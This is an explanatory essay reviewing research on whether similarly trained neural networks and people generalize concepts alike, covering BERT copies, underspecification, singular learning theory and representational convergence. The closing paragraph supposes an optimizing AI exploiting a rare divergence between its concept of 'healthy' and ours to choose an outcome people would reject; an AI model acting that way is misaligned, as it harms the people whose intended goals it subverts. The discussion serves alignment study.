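*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) shows how far similar systems can diverge. The researchers trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same language model and learned from the same examples, but they differed in the order of the examples and in the random starting values of a small final component that gave the answer.

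McCoy and colleagues tested the copies on ordinary examples and on unusual ones where a simple shortcut fails. The shortcut is to assume that a second sentence follows from the first if it uses only words from the first. This works for "Finally she turned back to him" and "She turned to him". It fails when the subject and object swap places, because "the lawyer visited the doctor" doesn't follow from "the doctor visited the lawyer".

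| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| All examples where the word-overlap shortcut fails | 5% | 55% |
| Subject and object exchanged | 0% | 66.2% |

On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of ordinary examples. When the subject and object changed places, the best and worst copies gave different answers 66.2% of the time. People find these sentences easy, so the right answer isn't in doubt. The copies were reasonably consistent on the other five of the test's six main categories, so unusual sentences didn't always cause disagreement.

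*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found the copies fall into two groups. One group used grammatical structure on these sentences, while the other mostly ignored word order. The groups' network weights also lay in separate regions of low error. The small number of distinct solutions might support the natural abstractions hypothesis, which predicts a discrete set of candidates, but the hypothesis also predicts that learners will choose the same ones, and these copies didn't.

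*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that the problem was widespread. A training procedure is underspecified, in the paper's terms, if it can produce many systems that do equally well on ordinary tests but may behave differently elsewhere. The researchers varied arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used in training, and found evidence of underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

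D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data reward the wrong rule. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Many networks trained on those pictures might learn to look for ink, and they would then agree with one another but not with a doctor about an unmarked cancer. In the underspecified case, the data don't contain enough information to separate the right rule from a shortcut. They compare this to a failure of positivity, the condition that wasn't met when doctors had never tried high doses of a drug.

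### Would more data make systems agree?

More data helps only if it contains cases where the rival rules differ. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that ordinary testing can't guarantee the safety of widely deployed, generally intelligent systems, because networks with equal performance in training can compute their answers differently. They draw on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how learning selects among a network's possible settings. For a learner that updates by the rules of probability, the theory gives each solution an approximate cost:

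cost = n × L + λ × ln n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average error per example, and λ measures its complexity. The learner favours the solution for which the formula gives the lower value.

Suppose a simple but wrong rule has an average error 0.001 higher than the right rule, and a complexity 10 lower. The learner favours the wrong rule until it has about 117,000 examples, after which the extra errors outweigh the lower complexity. But if the two rules differ only in cases that never occur, their average errors are equal. The wrong rule's advantage is then 10 × ln n, which grows with the number of examples, n.

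A preference for low complexity could therefore make AI systems converge on an answer for situations that never occur. They could still disagree with people, because λ depends on the network as well as the data, and people might find a different rule simpler. Real training also doesn't follow the theory exactly. The copies of BERT had the same design and data but still learned different rules.

### Agreement about unusual images

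More recent work compares networks' internal activity as well as their answers. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) trained image-recognition networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared pairs that had the same design but different random starting values. They gave both networks in a pair the same images, rotated one network's pattern of activity to fit the other's as closely as possible, and then measured the correlation between the two.

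They repeated the comparison with 17 sets of images that differed from the training photographs, such as stylized versions of them. The early layers of the networks, which respond to features like edges and textures, agreed about as well as before. The deeper layers, which respond to more task-specific features, agreed less, and the drop was larger for images that differed more from the training data. Networks trained without labels showed the same pattern.

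This is evidence against the idea that networks which agree about familiar images will also agree about unfamiliar ones, but it doesn't show that they extend a concept in conflicting ways. In the deeper layers, agreement was strongest on the image sets where the networks remained accurate. On the other sets, both networks may have failed to recognize what was in the picture. Networks can also give the same answers despite differences in their internal activity.

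Studies of convergence often use more ordinary images. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which argues that AI models are converging on a shared representation of reality, compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places from a standard dataset. The models had learned from varied data, including synthetic images, so their agreement is more informative than agreement between copies of one model. But a comparison on ordinary photographs can't show how the models would treat unprecedented scenes.

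Knowing in advance which images will cause disagreement would be useful. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, compared three vision models that had learned in different ways. For each image, they found the 50 images in a reference collection that each model treated as most similar to it. If two models' sets had 20 images in common, their agreement was 20/50, or 0.4.

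Agreement varied greatly from image to image, and the researchers could partly predict it from a single model's representation. Predicted and measured agreement correlated at 0.71 to 0.75, so the predictions accounted for a little over half of the variation. This supports the earlier claim that one can often identify doubtful cases beforehand. But the measure always uses 50 neighbours, even for an image unlike anything in the collection, so two models could have the same neighbours for an image that neither represents well.

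### Why trained systems agree

Agreement between systems is better evidence for natural abstractions if it comes from the structure of the world. *Do deep neural networks have brain like representations* makes this point about comparisons between AI systems and brains. *An ontology of representations* questions whether networks converge on real divisions in nature or on artefacts of their design or training data.

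Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the agreement between their image networks appeared during the first pass through the training data, well before accuracy stopped improving. They attribute it mainly to the networks' shared design and to statistical patterns in the images, not to the final solution of the task. Design alone doesn't explain the agreement, because training raised it in the deeper layers to almost six times its level in untrained networks. Agreement between small language models also developed early, peaking after about 8 to 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), although their predictions kept improving up to 300 billion. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their measures could have missed later changes.

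Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that the task matters more. If a task is hard enough, few small networks can solve it, so those that do must resemble one another. They define weak alignment as the ability to convert one network's activity into another's with a linear formula, and strong alignment as a match between individual units, apart from their scale. One theorem shows that if two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, at least a certain share of the units in the earlier layer must match:

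share of matching units ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the smallest number the task requires. If the layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80, at least 80 match. Another theorem shows that, for minimal networks that solve a hard task, weak alignment at the last layer spreads back to all earlier layers. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is "probably inevitable".

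Their definitions of alignment apply only to inputs that belong to the task. Suppose that two numbers, x1 and x2, are equal in every such input, and each network has a single unit:

Network A: the larger of x1 − 2 and 0

Network B: the larger of x2 − 2 and 0

The two networks' units match perfectly on every input in the task. But when x1 is 1 and x2 is 3, a combination outside the task, network A gives 0 and network B gives 1. So two networks can be as small and as closely aligned as possible and still disagree about a mismatched combination, as Alice and Bob did about (1,3).

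### Comparing AI systems with people

Most research comparing AI systems with people does not ask both to judge the same unprecedented cases. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports that, during training, models came to resemble human brain activity before their performance improved. For one vision model, the correlation between brain similarity and performance across all of training was 0.98. This suggests that learning useful features and becoming more brain-like go together, at least for the kinds of input tested.

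*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) describes vision models whose representations were adjusted to reflect human judgments of similarity. It reports that the adjusted models were more accurate on four tests in which the training and test images came from different subgroups of a category. For example, a model might learn "dog" from some breeds and be tested on others. One model also became 2.7 times as accurate at recognizing pets when trained on few examples.

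These results suggest that a more human-like representation helps a model extend human categories as people do. They also imply that the models' original representations didn't fully match ours. But people had already applied these categories to the test images, so the tests don't cover cases where people have no settled answer. Kapoor and colleagues cite earlier studies in which networks responded much as people do to familiar kinds of images but very differently to unfamiliar ones.

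### What a test can show about unrealized cases

Researchers produce every test input, so a test shows how a system treats a rare or withheld case, as in the earlier experiments on withheld combinations of colours and shapes. Whether the result also holds for cases that never occur depends on how researchers chose the test cases.

Random sampling can help researchers estimate agreement on situations that never occur. Suppose researchers could produce any of a million new combinations, and they produce 300 chosen at random. If an AI system and a group of people agree on all 300, the researchers can be 95% confident that the two disagree on fewer than 1% of the million, including the combinations that no one ever produces. The result doesn't cover combinations outside the million, such as those involving technology that no one has yet imagined.

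Researchers can also describe a case that has never existed, such as a person with an exact copy on Mars, and ask people and AI systems what they would call it. But a system may respond differently in the actual situation, where it would receive measurements instead of words. Researchers also can't tell from its answer which version of the concept its goals depend on.

Agreement in such a test could come from shared training data. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they would probably copy many human judgments even if the natural abstraction hypothesis were false. A stronger test would compare systems that learned about the same environment through different senses, from different data and for different purposes. Disagreement is easier to interpret when the systems are nearly identical. The copies of BERT had the same design and training examples, so their disagreement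 can't be due to differences in either.

A system that searches for ways to achieve its goal may find differences between its concepts and ours that random tests miss. Suppose its version of "healthy" differs from ours in one out of every million possible situations. A test on 10,000 random situations would have only about a 1% chance of including one where they differ. But if the system considers a billion plans that each lead to a different situation, the two versions would differ in about a thousand of those situations. If its version rates some of these higher than anything we would call healthy, it will choose one of them.
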